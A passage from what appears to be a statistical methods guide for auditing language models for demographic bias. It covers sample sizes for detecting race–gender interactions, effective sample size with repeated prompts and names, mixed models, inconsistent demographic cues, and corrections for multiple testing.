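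One of Gelman's readers would rather drop the assumed ratio and tell researchers only that the interaction's confidence interval will be at best twice as wide as the main effect's. (A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above.) This is sound advice for an auditor who has no basis for guessing the interaction's size. Another reader thinks the factor of sixteen is too low, because experiments rarely deliver their treatments perfectly. Names, for example, don't always convey the intended race or gender to the model. Suppose 70% of the names convey the intended race and, independently, 90% convey the intended gender, while the rest convey nothing. The measured race effect shrinks to 70% of its true size, but the interaction shrinks to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, so detecting it takes 2.5 times as much data.

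### How many responses

At the 5% level, a test has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and when the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that, the estimate has a 20% chance of falling short of the threshold. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *N* gives about 31.4(*s*/*d*)² responses for a main effect and 125.6(*s*/*d*)² for an interaction.

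| Effect to detect | One test | 738 tests, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 0.1 standard deviations | 3,140 | 9,310 |
| Interaction of 0.1 standard deviations | 12,560 | 37,300 |
| Interaction of 0.05 standard deviations | 50,200 | 149,000 |
| Interaction of 2 percentage points, approval rates near 50% | 78,500 | 233,000 |

The last row is the largest because each yes-or-no decision carries little information. When a model approves about half the applicants, the standard deviation of a single decision is 0.5, so 2 percentage points is only 0.04 standard deviations.

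The right-hand column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With the 738 cells that Rahul and colleagues tested, an estimate must be at least 3.98 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which roughly triples the amount of data needed. Without more data, the correction lowers the power from 80% to about 12%.

Facchini's startup audit made 5,400 calls per run of a model. If those calls were independent, the audit would have 80% power to detect a gender effect of about 0.08 standard deviations and an interaction between gender and university tier of about 0.15. Repeated calls with the same founder's name are not fully independent, so the smallest effects it could detect with that power are larger.

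The required sample size also depends on the scale of measurement. In the earlier loan example, about 2,040 applications give 80% power to detect the additive interaction of 10 percentage points. In log-odds, the interaction in the same decisions is 0.17, and detecting it with the same power takes about 30,200 applications. An auditor who uses logistic regression by default may therefore find no interaction in a dataset that is more than large enough to detect the additive one.

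### Matched versions of the same case

So far every response has come from a different case. A correspondence audit can do better by submitting the same résumé in all four versions. A strong résumé raises all four ratings, and this shared part cancels when the auditor subtracts one gap from the other. If the ratings of any two versions have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the difference of differences becomes

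4*s*√(1 − *ρ*)/√*N*,

so the required number of responses shrinks by the factor 1 − *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12,560 responses in the table fall to 6,280. With a correlation of 0.9 they fall to 1,256, or four versions of 314 résumés. The gain is large when most of the variation in ratings comes from the quality of the résumés and small when the model's ratings are erratic.

The simulation by MRC CBU agrees with the formula. When the measurements came from the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.5, power rose from about 35% to about 60% with the same number of measurements. Matching on one attribute was enough to increase power for the interaction. An auditor could therefore swap the gender on each résumé while using different résumés for Black and white applicants. This would increase power for the interaction as much as for the gender effect, but not for the race effect. The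 analysis has to account for the matching, for example by computing one difference of differences per résumé and averaging them.

Rahul and colleagues used matched sets to test for an interaction between caste and class, a pair of attributes for which their main sample had too little data. They had left out 47 of the caste-class cells because each held fewer than 50 personas. They tested the cell for poor working-class Dalits but flagged it in at most 2 of the 13 open models. In the matched sets, they changed personas from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, separately and together, and held everything else fixed. For comparison, they made two small changes that they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. The caste-class interaction was larger than the comparison interaction in 12 of the 13 open models. Matching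 only partly explains the difference from the main sample, because this design also puts all its data into one combination.

### Power analysis by simulation

The formulas require equal cell sizes, equal spread and a simple test. Many audits meet none of these conditions. They use a handful of names per group or ratings rounded to whole numbers, or they test hundreds of cells jointly. An auditor can still estimate power by simulating data with a known interaction and counting how often the planned analysis detects it. *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs* describes the procedure, which for an audit runs as follows.

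1. Write down the average expected in each cell, including the smallest interaction worth finding, and the spread of responses around it.
2. Generate an artificial dataset of the planned size. Give it the audit's real structure, so that if ten names share a cell, each name gets its own small random shift.
3. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real data, with any correction for multiple tests, and record whether it flags the interaction.
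4. Repeat the second and third steps a few thousand times.
5. Calculate the share of datasets in which the analysis flagged the interaction. This is the power.
6. Repeat everything for other sample sizes until the power is high enough.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which is precise enough for planning. The auditor should also run the simulation with the interaction set to zero, so that the share of datasets flagged is the false positive rate. If that rate is well above 5%, the analysis is faulty and a high power means little. On the invented table with 25 résumés per cell, the power simulation should give about 50%, as the formula does.

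Rahul and colleagues did something similar for their own test. They built artificial datasets from models' real answers, kept the main effects, removed the interactions and then shifted chosen cells by a known amount. When they shifted a single random cell by half a standard deviation of the leftover variation, the test found it only 6% of the time, even with 10,000 personas. It found shifts of a full standard deviation 90% of the time. In a different scenario, with twenty shifted cells, the test found 76% of the half-deviation shifts. The cells in this audit differ more than twentyfold in size, so a single power figure summarizes it poorly. Reporting power separately for small and large cells is more useful.

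### Significant estimates are too large

Low power also inflates the estimated size of the interactions an auditor does find. Suppose the true interaction equals one standard error. An estimate is significant only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so every significant estimate overstates the interaction's size by a factor of at least 1.96. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor of overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. In this example, the power is about 17% and the exaggeration ratio is about 2.5. At 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12.

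In the invented table, with 25 résumés per cell, the true departure is two standard errors. About half of audits this size would detect it, and their estimates would average 2.8 points instead of 2. The problem is worse for an auditor who chose the sample size to detect only the main effect. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for a main effect has 10% power for an interaction half as large, and that significant estimates of that interaction average more than three times the true size.

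An example from Gelman and Carlin shows that a large sample can still be too small when the effect is small. A 2007 study of 2,972 Americans reported that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. Based on other research on sex ratios, they expected any true difference to be well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this sample would overstate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

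Correcting for many tests makes the exaggeration worse because only more extreme estimates pass a stricter threshold. For an effect of 2.8 standard errors, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 in a single test and about 1.6 with the Bonferroni threshold for 738 tests. The correction still limits false positives, but the sizes of the flagged interactions need to be estimated from new data. When Rahul and colleagues drew a fresh sample of 5,000 personas for five models, about half of the flagged cells were significant again. Exaggeration in the first sample, the lower power of a sample half the size, and false positives among the original flags could each explain part of why the rest were not.

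Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that these calculations help with neither the design of studies nor the interpretation of results. Lakens would rather teach researchers about the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant in their study. This is simple to compute for an audit. With 100 résumés and a standard deviation of 10, no difference of differences below 7.8 points can reach significance. In a reply printed with the post, Gelman still recommends the calculations and adds a broader rule, "never collect data before doing a simulation study first".

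*Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022) accepts that an observed effect is exaggerated if there is good evidence that the true effect is smaller, but denies that this is an argument about power. Getting such evidence is the hard part of the method, because the exaggeration ratio depends on an assumed true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumption come from outside the study. Auditors of language models have few good sources for it, because published interactions have often been selected for statistical significance too.

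### Showing that an interaction is absent or small

A non-significant result does not show that there is no interaction, though it is just as often misread that way. Suppose an auditor with 100 résumés estimates a difference of differences of 3 points, with a standard error of 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to 10.8. It includes zero, so the interaction is not significant, but it also includes the 8 points in the invented table. The audit therefore cannot distinguish between no interaction and a large one. Rahul and colleagues similarly warn that a cell their test does not flag may still hold an interaction too small for the test to detect, and may still be harmful.

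To conclude that an interaction is negligible, an auditor has to choose a margin within which it counts as negligible, say 4 points, and run an equivalence test. This test reverses the usual null hypothesis, assuming instead that the interaction is at least 4 points in either direction. The auditor runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an interaction of +4 or more and one against −4 or less. If both reject, the auditor can conclude that the interaction lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

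The 100 résumés fail this test because their 90% interval runs from −3.6 to 9.6. With 1,600 résumés, the standard error is 1 point, so an estimate of 1 point would have a 90% interval from −0.6 to 2.6, which lies within the margin. An estimate of 2.2 points would differ significantly from zero, and its interval would also lie within the margin, so the auditor could report that an interaction exists but is smaller than 4 points.

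An equivalence test needs at least as much data as an ordinary test. If the true interaction is zero, an 80% chance of confirming that it lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero takes about 13,700 independent responses, compared with 12,560 to detect an interaction of that size. For a margin of 2 percentage points with approval rates near 50%, it takes about 85,600. The auditor must base the margin on the purpose of the audit, for instance on how many wrongly refused loans it would permit, and set it before seeing the data. Otherwise, the auditor could choose a margin wide enough for almost any result to pass.

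### Who bears the burden of proof

The ordinary test and the equivalence test differ in what the auditor presumes when data are scarce. Himmelreich and colleagues describe the same choice for testing whether a model performs well enough for every group, for example whether it is at least 70% accurate for each. The same logic applies to testing for interactions.

Their optimist presumes that the model is fair. Let *m* be the accuracy observed in a group of *n* people and *c* the required level. The optimist declares the model unfair only if, for some group,

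*m* + 1.64√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*) < *c*.

Their pessimist presumes that the model is unfair, and declares it fair only if, for every group,

*m* − 1.64√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*) > *c*.

When the required accuracy is 70%, the optimist and the pessimist nearly agree about a group of 1,000. The optimist fails the model if its accuracy is below about 68%, and the pessimist passes it if its accuracy is above about 72%. They disagree much more about a group of ten. If the model is right about five of the ten, the optimist passes it because the upper limit on its accuracy is 76%. If it is right about eight, the pessimist fails it because the lower limit is 59%, even though its observed accuracy of 80% exceeds the requirement.

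The formula fails in the smallest groups because its standard error is zero when every prediction is right or every prediction is wrong. Exact binomial probabilities give sensible limits. A model that is 70% accurate is wrong about both members of a group of two 9% of the time, so two people are too few to show at the 5% level that a model's accuracy is below 70%. Showing that its accuracy in a group is above 70% takes at least nine people, with every prediction correct.

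Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate similar limits for gaps in selection rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected for the group's disadvantage to be statistically significant. If it rejects 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 people for the disadvantage to be significant. A hiring system that turns most people away can therefore exclude a small group completely without failing a test that assumes fairness by default. These limits apply to a gap between one group and everyone else, and detecting an interaction takes even more data.

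The rules also create different incentives. Under the optimist's rule, a company may prefer not to collect data on a group that its model treats badly, since more data could only lead to a finding against the model. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on growing shares of 18 datasets. Both the optimist's and the pessimist's measures tended to improve as the data grew, which they take as a sign that the optimist's rule did not discourage data collection in these cases. But their models also learned from the extra data. Sending more test cases to a language model that is already trained does not improve it, so the incentive not to collect them remains.

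The pessimist's rule encourages data collection but can be impossible to satisfy. If a model is fair to 100 groups, and each has enough data to pass 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them pass only about 0.6% of the time. With real records, one group of eight people is enough to block approval permanently. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest choosing the rule according to the ethical risks of the model's use, with the pessimist's rule better suited to more dangerous uses. That rule is also more practical in a correspondence audit, where the auditor can write more test cases for any group, than in an audit of past decisions, where the size of each group is fixed.

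## What counts as an independent observation

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent responses, which few audits collect. A typical audit pairs a small number of prompts with a small number of names and sends each combination to the model many times. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and so do responses to the same name. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would provide as much information, can therefore be a small fraction of the number collected.

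### Repeating the same prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know the average score a model gives to some kind of résumé, and runs 10 résumés 100 times each. The 1,000 scores vary for two reasons: some résumés are better than others, and the model may score the same résumé differently from run to run. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the total variance (the squared standard deviation) that comes from differences between résumés. With *m* runs of each prompt, the squared standard error of the average is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor called the design effect,

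1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. If half of the variance comes from differences between résumés, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20.

More runs would not help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by *ρ*, which here is 10/0.5 = 20. Ten runs of each résumé give about 18 effective observations, so the other 900 responses add fewer than two. If the auditor had spread the 1,000 responses over 100 résumés, with ten runs each, the effective sample size would be about 182.

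Repeats add even less information at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word, so *ρ* is close to 1 and the 1,000 responses count as about 10 independent observations. Morla and colleagues ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B at this setting and found that its repeated responses were almost identical in six of their test conditions. Some variation can remain because model hosting services do not always ensure identical outputs.

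Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, because this can turn noise between runs into differences between prompts, and repetition averages out only the former. In an audit it can also create a false interaction. Suppose a model approves a typical application 70% of the time for white men, 60% for white women, 55% for Black men and 45% for Black women. The gender gap is 10 points for both races, so the effects of race and gender add exactly. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it approves the first three applicants and refuses the Black woman, and gender appears to matter only for Black applicants. An auditor should therefore test at the temperature that the deployed system uses. If the answer is a single word such as "yes", Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to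 that word, which gives the average of unlimited runs from one call.

### When every prompt appears in every version

The design effect computed from raw scores greatly overstates the uncertainty in most correspondence audits. These audits submit every version of each prompt and measure differences between groups, so the quality of the résumé cancels, as the previous section showed. Variation in the identity effect itself does not cancel. A model might penalize Black women on résumés for sales jobs but not for nursing jobs, and an audit with only a few résumés could by chance contain mostly one kind.

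Let *τ* be the standard deviation, across prompts, of the true difference of differences, and let *σ* be the standard deviation between runs of one version. With *J* prompts and *m* runs of each of the four versions, the standard error of the average difference of differences is

√((*τ*² + 4*σ*²/*m*)/*J*).

Running each of the four versions of 10 résumés 25 times produces 1,000 responses. As before, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of their variance comes from the résumés, so *σ*² is 50. If the interaction is the same for every résumé, *τ* is zero and the standard error is 0.89 points, which agrees with the earlier formula for matched versions. If the interaction varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error rises to 1.55, the same as about 330 responses would give if the interaction did not vary. More runs of the same 10 résumés could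 not reduce the standard error below 1.26. With the same variation between résumés, running 250 résumés once in each version gives a standard error of 0.93, also from 1,000 responses.

An auditor who applied the effective sample size of 20 from the raw scores would get a standard error of 8.9 points, nearly six times too large. Computing one difference of differences per résumé, as suggested earlier for matched versions, avoids both mistakes. The spread of these differences reflects both the noise between runs and the variation between résumés. Because ten résumés give only a rough estimate of that spread, the estimated interaction must lie 2.26 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

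### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors extend this approach to less tidy data, in which some prompts have more responses than others. Social scientists developed them, and Miller introduced them to language model evaluation. A cluster is a group of related scores, such as all the scores for one prompt. The auditor subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the results within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. If *s*<sub>ic</sub> is score *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average of all *n* scores, then

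SE = (1/*n*) √(Σ<sub>c</sub> (Σ<sub>i</sub> (*s*<sub>ic</sub> − *s̄*))²).

When scores within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations largely cancel, and the formula gives about the same standard error as the ordinary one. When the scores move together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, it barely changed.

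For an audit, the scores in the formula should be differences between versions of the same prompt, so that the difficulty the versions share cancels out before the calculation. The formula is unreliable with few clusters, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a small-sample correction. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is meant to make such calculations routine in model evaluation.

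*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) estimates the effective sample size of a large experiment on models used as judges. The experiment tested whether a model changes its yes-or-no verdict on an item, such as a piece of code or a forum comment, after a conversation filled mostly with "yes" or mostly with "no" verdicts. It collected 84,088 responses from 12 models and reduced them to 8,387 scores, each comparing the verdicts on one item with and without the earlier conversation. There were only 63 items, so each supplied about 133 scores. The intraclass correlation for items was low, at 0.066, but with that many scores per item the design effect is 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7. Temkit puts the effective sample size at about 870. This is the right correlation to use because each score is already a difference, so it measures how much the effect varies between items.

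Resampling whole items instead of single scores changed one of the conclusions. For the 21 content-moderation items, an ordinary test gave a p-value below 10<sup>−7</sup> even after correction for multiple tests. When Temkit resampled whole items, the 95% interval ran from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero. In another comparison, the estimate was 20.9 standard errors from zero when every score counted as independent, and 3.9 when each of the 63 items counted as one observation.

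The figure of 870 is only a rough guide. Temkit's interval for the overall effect, also from resampled items, is about twice as wide as one that ignores clustering, which would correspond to between 2,000 and 3,000 observations. The figure also takes the twelve models as given. Models had a smaller intraclass correlation than items, 0.026, but there were far fewer of them. For a claim about other items and other models, the squared standard error is the variance of the scores multiplied by

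0.066/63 + 0.026/12 + 0.908/8,387 ≈ 1/300.

The effective sample size is then about 300, and the models contribute twice as much uncertainty as the items. Each source's contribution is proportional to its share of the variance divided by the number of units sampled from it, so the models can contribute the most uncertainty even with a small share of the variance, because there are only twelve of them.

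### Names as a sample

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes an error that Clark in 1973 called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists tested a few words or sentences and drew conclusions about language in general, although their results could have come from quirks of those particular materials. An audit that uses only a few names could make the same mistake.

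Each name belongs to only one cell, so its peculiarities don't cancel out of the difference of differences the way a prompt's difficulty does. If each cell has *k* names, and the model's average score varies between names in the same cell with a standard deviation of *ν*, the names alone give the difference of differences a standard error of 2*ν*/√*k*, no matter how many résumés or runs are added.

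The table assumes *ν* is 2 points. The audit with 40 names per cell is *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which used 320 first names in résumés.

| Names per cell | Standard error from names alone | Audit with this many names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | |
| 2 | 2.8 points | *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* |
| 5 | 1.8 points | *The Audit Decides the Verdict* |
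| 20 | 0.9 points | Gaebler and colleagues |
| 40 | 0.6 points | *Bias in the Tails* |

With five names per cell, a study would have 80% power to detect a difference of differences only if it were about 5 points or more, no matter how many résumés it used.

How much results vary from name to name depends on the model and the task. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, whose five models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the standard deviation between name pairs was only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome, and leaving out any one of the 40 pairs changed no main comparison by more than 0.02. In contrast, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that individual scores sometimes diverged sharply across 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names, although it found no significant association between surname category and score.

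A few names also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between names. In one extension of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the statistical model could not separate the variation it attributed to names from the effect of race, and its interval was five times wider than the original, despite four times the data. Vohra and Ravikiran, who ran the audit, switched to a simpler analysis that clusters on sets of ranked applications. This gives a narrower interval but does not account for variation between names, so the interval applies only to the names they used.

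### Random effects for prompts, names and models

Clustering on prompts does not account for names, which recur across prompts. A mixed model can handle several overlapping groupings at once. It has fixed effects for the quantities the auditor wants to estimate, here race, gender and their interaction. It also has random effects for prompts, names and models, which it treats as draws from larger populations whose variation it estimates:

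score = race + gender + race × gender + *prompt* + *name* + *model* + noise.

The terms in italics are random intercepts. Each raises or lowers all the scores that share a prompt, a name or a model. An intercept for each prompt captures how strong the résumé is, but not whether the interaction differs from one résumé to the next. For that, the auditor needs a random slope, which lets the interaction itself vary between prompts. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that *τ* is zero. The minimal code in *A validity-guided workflow* has only random intercepts, with a note that slopes may be needed when the tested condition varies within items. In a correspondence audit it always does. (Random effects for the cells themselves serve a different purpose, partial pooling.)

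An auditor can run a small pilot to estimate how much the effect varies between prompts, names and models, and then in the next audit include more of whichever contributes most to the standard error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends this kind of planning for language models that rate learners' writing or speech.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) applied mixed models to 495,936 responses from 24 language models. It measured how often the language models refuse requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and whether refusal depends on nationality, the language of the request, or whether the user is an AI agent. Most of its tests have random intercepts for request and language model, plus a random slope that lets the effect of the tested condition differ between language models. This prevents strong biases in a few language models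 from being mistaken for a general pattern just because each one answered thousands of requests. The tests have no such slope for requests, so their intervals may be too narrow for claims about new requests.

For some questions the sample is just the 24 models. Half come from Chinese developers and half from US developers, and the odds of refusing a power-shifting request were 2.3 times as high for the Chinese models. The comparison used 13,824 responses, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.067, or 0.081 with a small-sample correction).

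Martorell and colleagues also tested differences between conditions directly, which avoids the error that Gelman and Stern described. Requests to reduce another party's power were refused more often when that party was larger, such as a whole society instead of one person (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). The trend was not significant for requests in which the user gains power at nobody's expense (p = 0.20). But the two trends were nearly the same size, with the odds of refusal rising by factors of 1.68 and 1.62 per step in scale, and the direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.83). The trend for requests to take power from someone else was steeper, and it did differ significantly from the trend for gains at nobody's expense.

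### Different cues for the same group

Names, dialect, past conversations and explicit statements can all indicate a user's identity to a model. An audit that uses only one of these kinds of cue has a sample size of one when counting kinds of cue, and adding more names to a name-based audit does not change that.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) compared all four kinds of cue in 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice, and the cues signaled the user's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), except that dialect signaled only race. GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, answered the prompts. The situations are less varied than the number of prompts implies, because all the prompts come from 185 descriptions of symptoms, 100 job profiles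 and 197 legal scenarios, combined with different question wordings, cities and cues.

For each prompt, the study measured how much adding a cue changed the response, then checked whether two cues for the same group changed the responses to the same prompts in the same way. Names and explicit statements agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84. Past conversations correlated at about 0.7 with other kinds of cue, and African American dialect at only about 0.49. Three lists of names agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. But responses to Black names and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so much of the agreement between lists must come from the presence of any name, whichever group it signals.

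The choice of cue could reverse the apparent bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave Black–white differences of opposite sign, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. Tonneau and colleagues compared individual cues with the direction most cues agreed on, and found that a single cue gave a different direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement between cues rather than error, because the majority direction may be wrong.

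One reason for the disagreement is that models often miss the intended signal. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from explicit statements, but only 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% from past conversations. The cues also change other parts of the prompt, since dialect changes the wording of the request and past conversations add new topics and length.

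Four kinds of cue are too few and too different to treat as a random sample with a meaningful average. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across them. An audit of race–gender interactions has fewer cues to choose from, since each cue must signal both attributes or be combined with another that signals the missing one.

### What each design allows an auditor to claim

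The claim determines whether prompts, names or models should be treated as a sample. If the claim concerns one exact prompt, repeated runs in separate sessions are independent observations, and one run is too few. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking a single output as typical of a prompt can make random variation look like an effect of the prompt's wording. For broader claims, the auditor must also vary the prompts, names or models that the claim generalizes over, and include the resulting variation in the standard error.

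| What the auditor samples | What a finding applies to |
|---|---|
| Runs only | This model, with this prompt and these names |
| Runs and prompts | This model and these names, on prompts of this kind |
| Runs, prompts and names | This model, on prompts and names of this kind |
| Runs, prompts, names and models | Models, prompts and names of these kinds |

A narrow claim is often more useful than a broad one. An employer who screens applicants with one model and one set of instructions needs to know how that combination's output varies across résumés and names. A study for that employer can keep both the model and the instructions fixed, and adding other models would not make its answer more precise. A warning about models that score résumés under any instructions requires a study that also varies the instructions.

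Claims about models in general are the hardest to support, because researchers don't choose models at random, several usually come from the same developer, and new ones replace them within months. Vohra and Ravikiran say their pooled estimates describe the five models they tested. Martorell and colleagues list which of their tests hold the 24 models fixed, and say that these "describe these models rather than models in general".

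An average across models can also hide differences between them. In *PowerBench*, the average refusal rate differed by at most 5 percentage points between the eight languages for any type of request. Yet individual models refused more often in some languages than in others, by more than chance would explain. Those languages varied so much from model to model that the differences largely canceled out in the average.

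## Controlling false positives across many groups

Suppose an auditor tests three models on three tasks: scoring applicants, suggesting a starting salary and deciding whom to interview. For each model and task, the auditor tests for two interactions, race with gender and race with age, which makes 18 tests. If none of these interactions exists, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or about 60%. With 738 tests, the number of cells in the audit by Rahul and colleagues, at least one false positive would be practically certain.

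### Which error rate to limit

The 60% is a family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Statisticians call the set a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the flagged cells. If an audit flags *R* cells and *V* of them are false positives, then

family-wise error rate = P(*V* ≥ 1), and false discovery rate = E[*V*/max(*R*, 1)].

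If no interactions exist, every flag is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal. They differ when some interactions are real. For example, if an audit flags 40 cells and two of those flags are false, the audit counts as a family-wise error, but only 5% of its flags are false.

A report that publicly accuses a named company of mistreating a particular group needs a low family-wise error rate, because one false accusation does harm and the company will probably dispute every item. The false discovery rate is better suited to a list of cells for colleagues to investigate, where a false positive only leads to a further check. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider it worse to certify a model as fair to a group when it isn't than to flag a group wrongly, so they limit the family-wise error rate for certificates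 and only the false discovery rate for flags. This makes sense for a company or court examining a system it uses, but less so for a press release.

The false discovery rate also applies only to the whole list. If a journalist picks the three most surprising cells out of 40, all three could be false positives.

### Four procedures

The Bonferroni correction, which the earlier power calculations used, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive across the ten tests is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

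Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes flags more tests. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Every test before that point counts as a finding.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. The auditor again sorts the p-values, but compares the *k*-th smallest of *m* with 0.05*k*/*m*. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value, even one that missed its own threshold.

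The table applies these rules to ten p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | all above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.050 |
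| Tests flagged | | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without correction, the auditor would have flagged five. Holm stops at the second test because its p-value, 0.008, is above the threshold of 0.0056. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three.

The difference between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg grows with the number of tests. Suppose the tests are independent and 50 of 738 cells have a true interaction of 2.8 standard errors, which a single test would detect 80% of the time. Bonferroni would find about 6 of the 50, while Benjamini–Hochberg would find about 16, along with slightly less than one false positive on average.

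The Westfall–Young maximum-statistic method limits the family-wise error rate, like Bonferroni, but takes its threshold from the data.

1. Divide each estimate by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. Create an artificial dataset in which no interaction exists but the tests are as correlated as in the real data.
3. Run every test on the artificial dataset and record only the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a few thousand times.
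5. Find the value that 95% of the recorded maximums stay below, and flag every real result above it.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In a correspondence audit with matched résumés, each résumé gives one difference of differences per test. If no interaction exists and chance variation is symmetric, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The auditor can therefore create artificial data by picking résumés at random and reversing the signs of all the differences from each one picked, which preserves the correlation between tests. Shuffling the race labels would be a mistake because it would also remove the main effect of race, so the artificial data would match the null hypothesis that race makes no difference at all.

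All four procedures leave the estimates alone and change only the threshold. Partial pooling, the subject of the next section, changes the estimates instead.

### What correlated tests change

Tests in an audit are rarely independent, because they share résumés, names and models. Neither Bonferroni nor Holm requires independence, although Himmelreich and colleagues present Bonferroni as a correction for independent groups. But correlation can make both corrections needlessly strict. If 18 tests always agreed, the family-wise error rate would be 5% without any correction, yet Bonferroni would still require a p-value below 0.0028.

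Tests for an interaction can be completely redundant. In a balanced two-by-two table, all four cells depart from their additive predictions by the same amount, so testing each cell repeats the same test four times. Bonferroni would require an estimate 2.50 standard errors from zero, while the maximum-statistic method would require 1.96 because it accounts for the four results always matching.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive correlation, but not for every pattern of correlation. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for every pattern because it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 7.2 for 738. It flags only one of the ten p-values above.

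Correlation also makes false positives cluster. If one odd name appears in twenty of the tested cells, it can trigger twenty false flags. The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical audits, so at a rate of 5%, most audits could have no false flags while a few have many.

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a wrong standard error. Suppose an auditor treats repeated runs of the same prompts as independent and therefore gets standard errors half as large as they should be. An estimate that appears to be 3.98 standard errors from zero, the Bonferroni threshold for 738 tests, is actually 1.99 standard errors away. About 34 of 738 true null hypotheses would be wrongly rejected.

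### Which tests belong together

Every correction depends on which tests the auditor counts as one family. Suppose the auditor in the opening example finds a p-value of 0.004 for the race–gender interaction in one model's salary suggestions. That result could be significant after correction in a small family but not in a large one.

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Verdict on p = 0.004 |
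|---|---|---|---|
| One model on one task | 2 | 0.025 | Flagged |
| One model on all tasks | 6 | 0.0083 | Flagged |
| Whole study | 18 | 0.0028 | Not flagged |

Splitting the tests into smaller families raises the probability of at least one false positive somewhere in the study. If each of the three models has its own family and the families are independent, that probability is 14%. With nine independent families, one for each combination of model and task, it is 37%.

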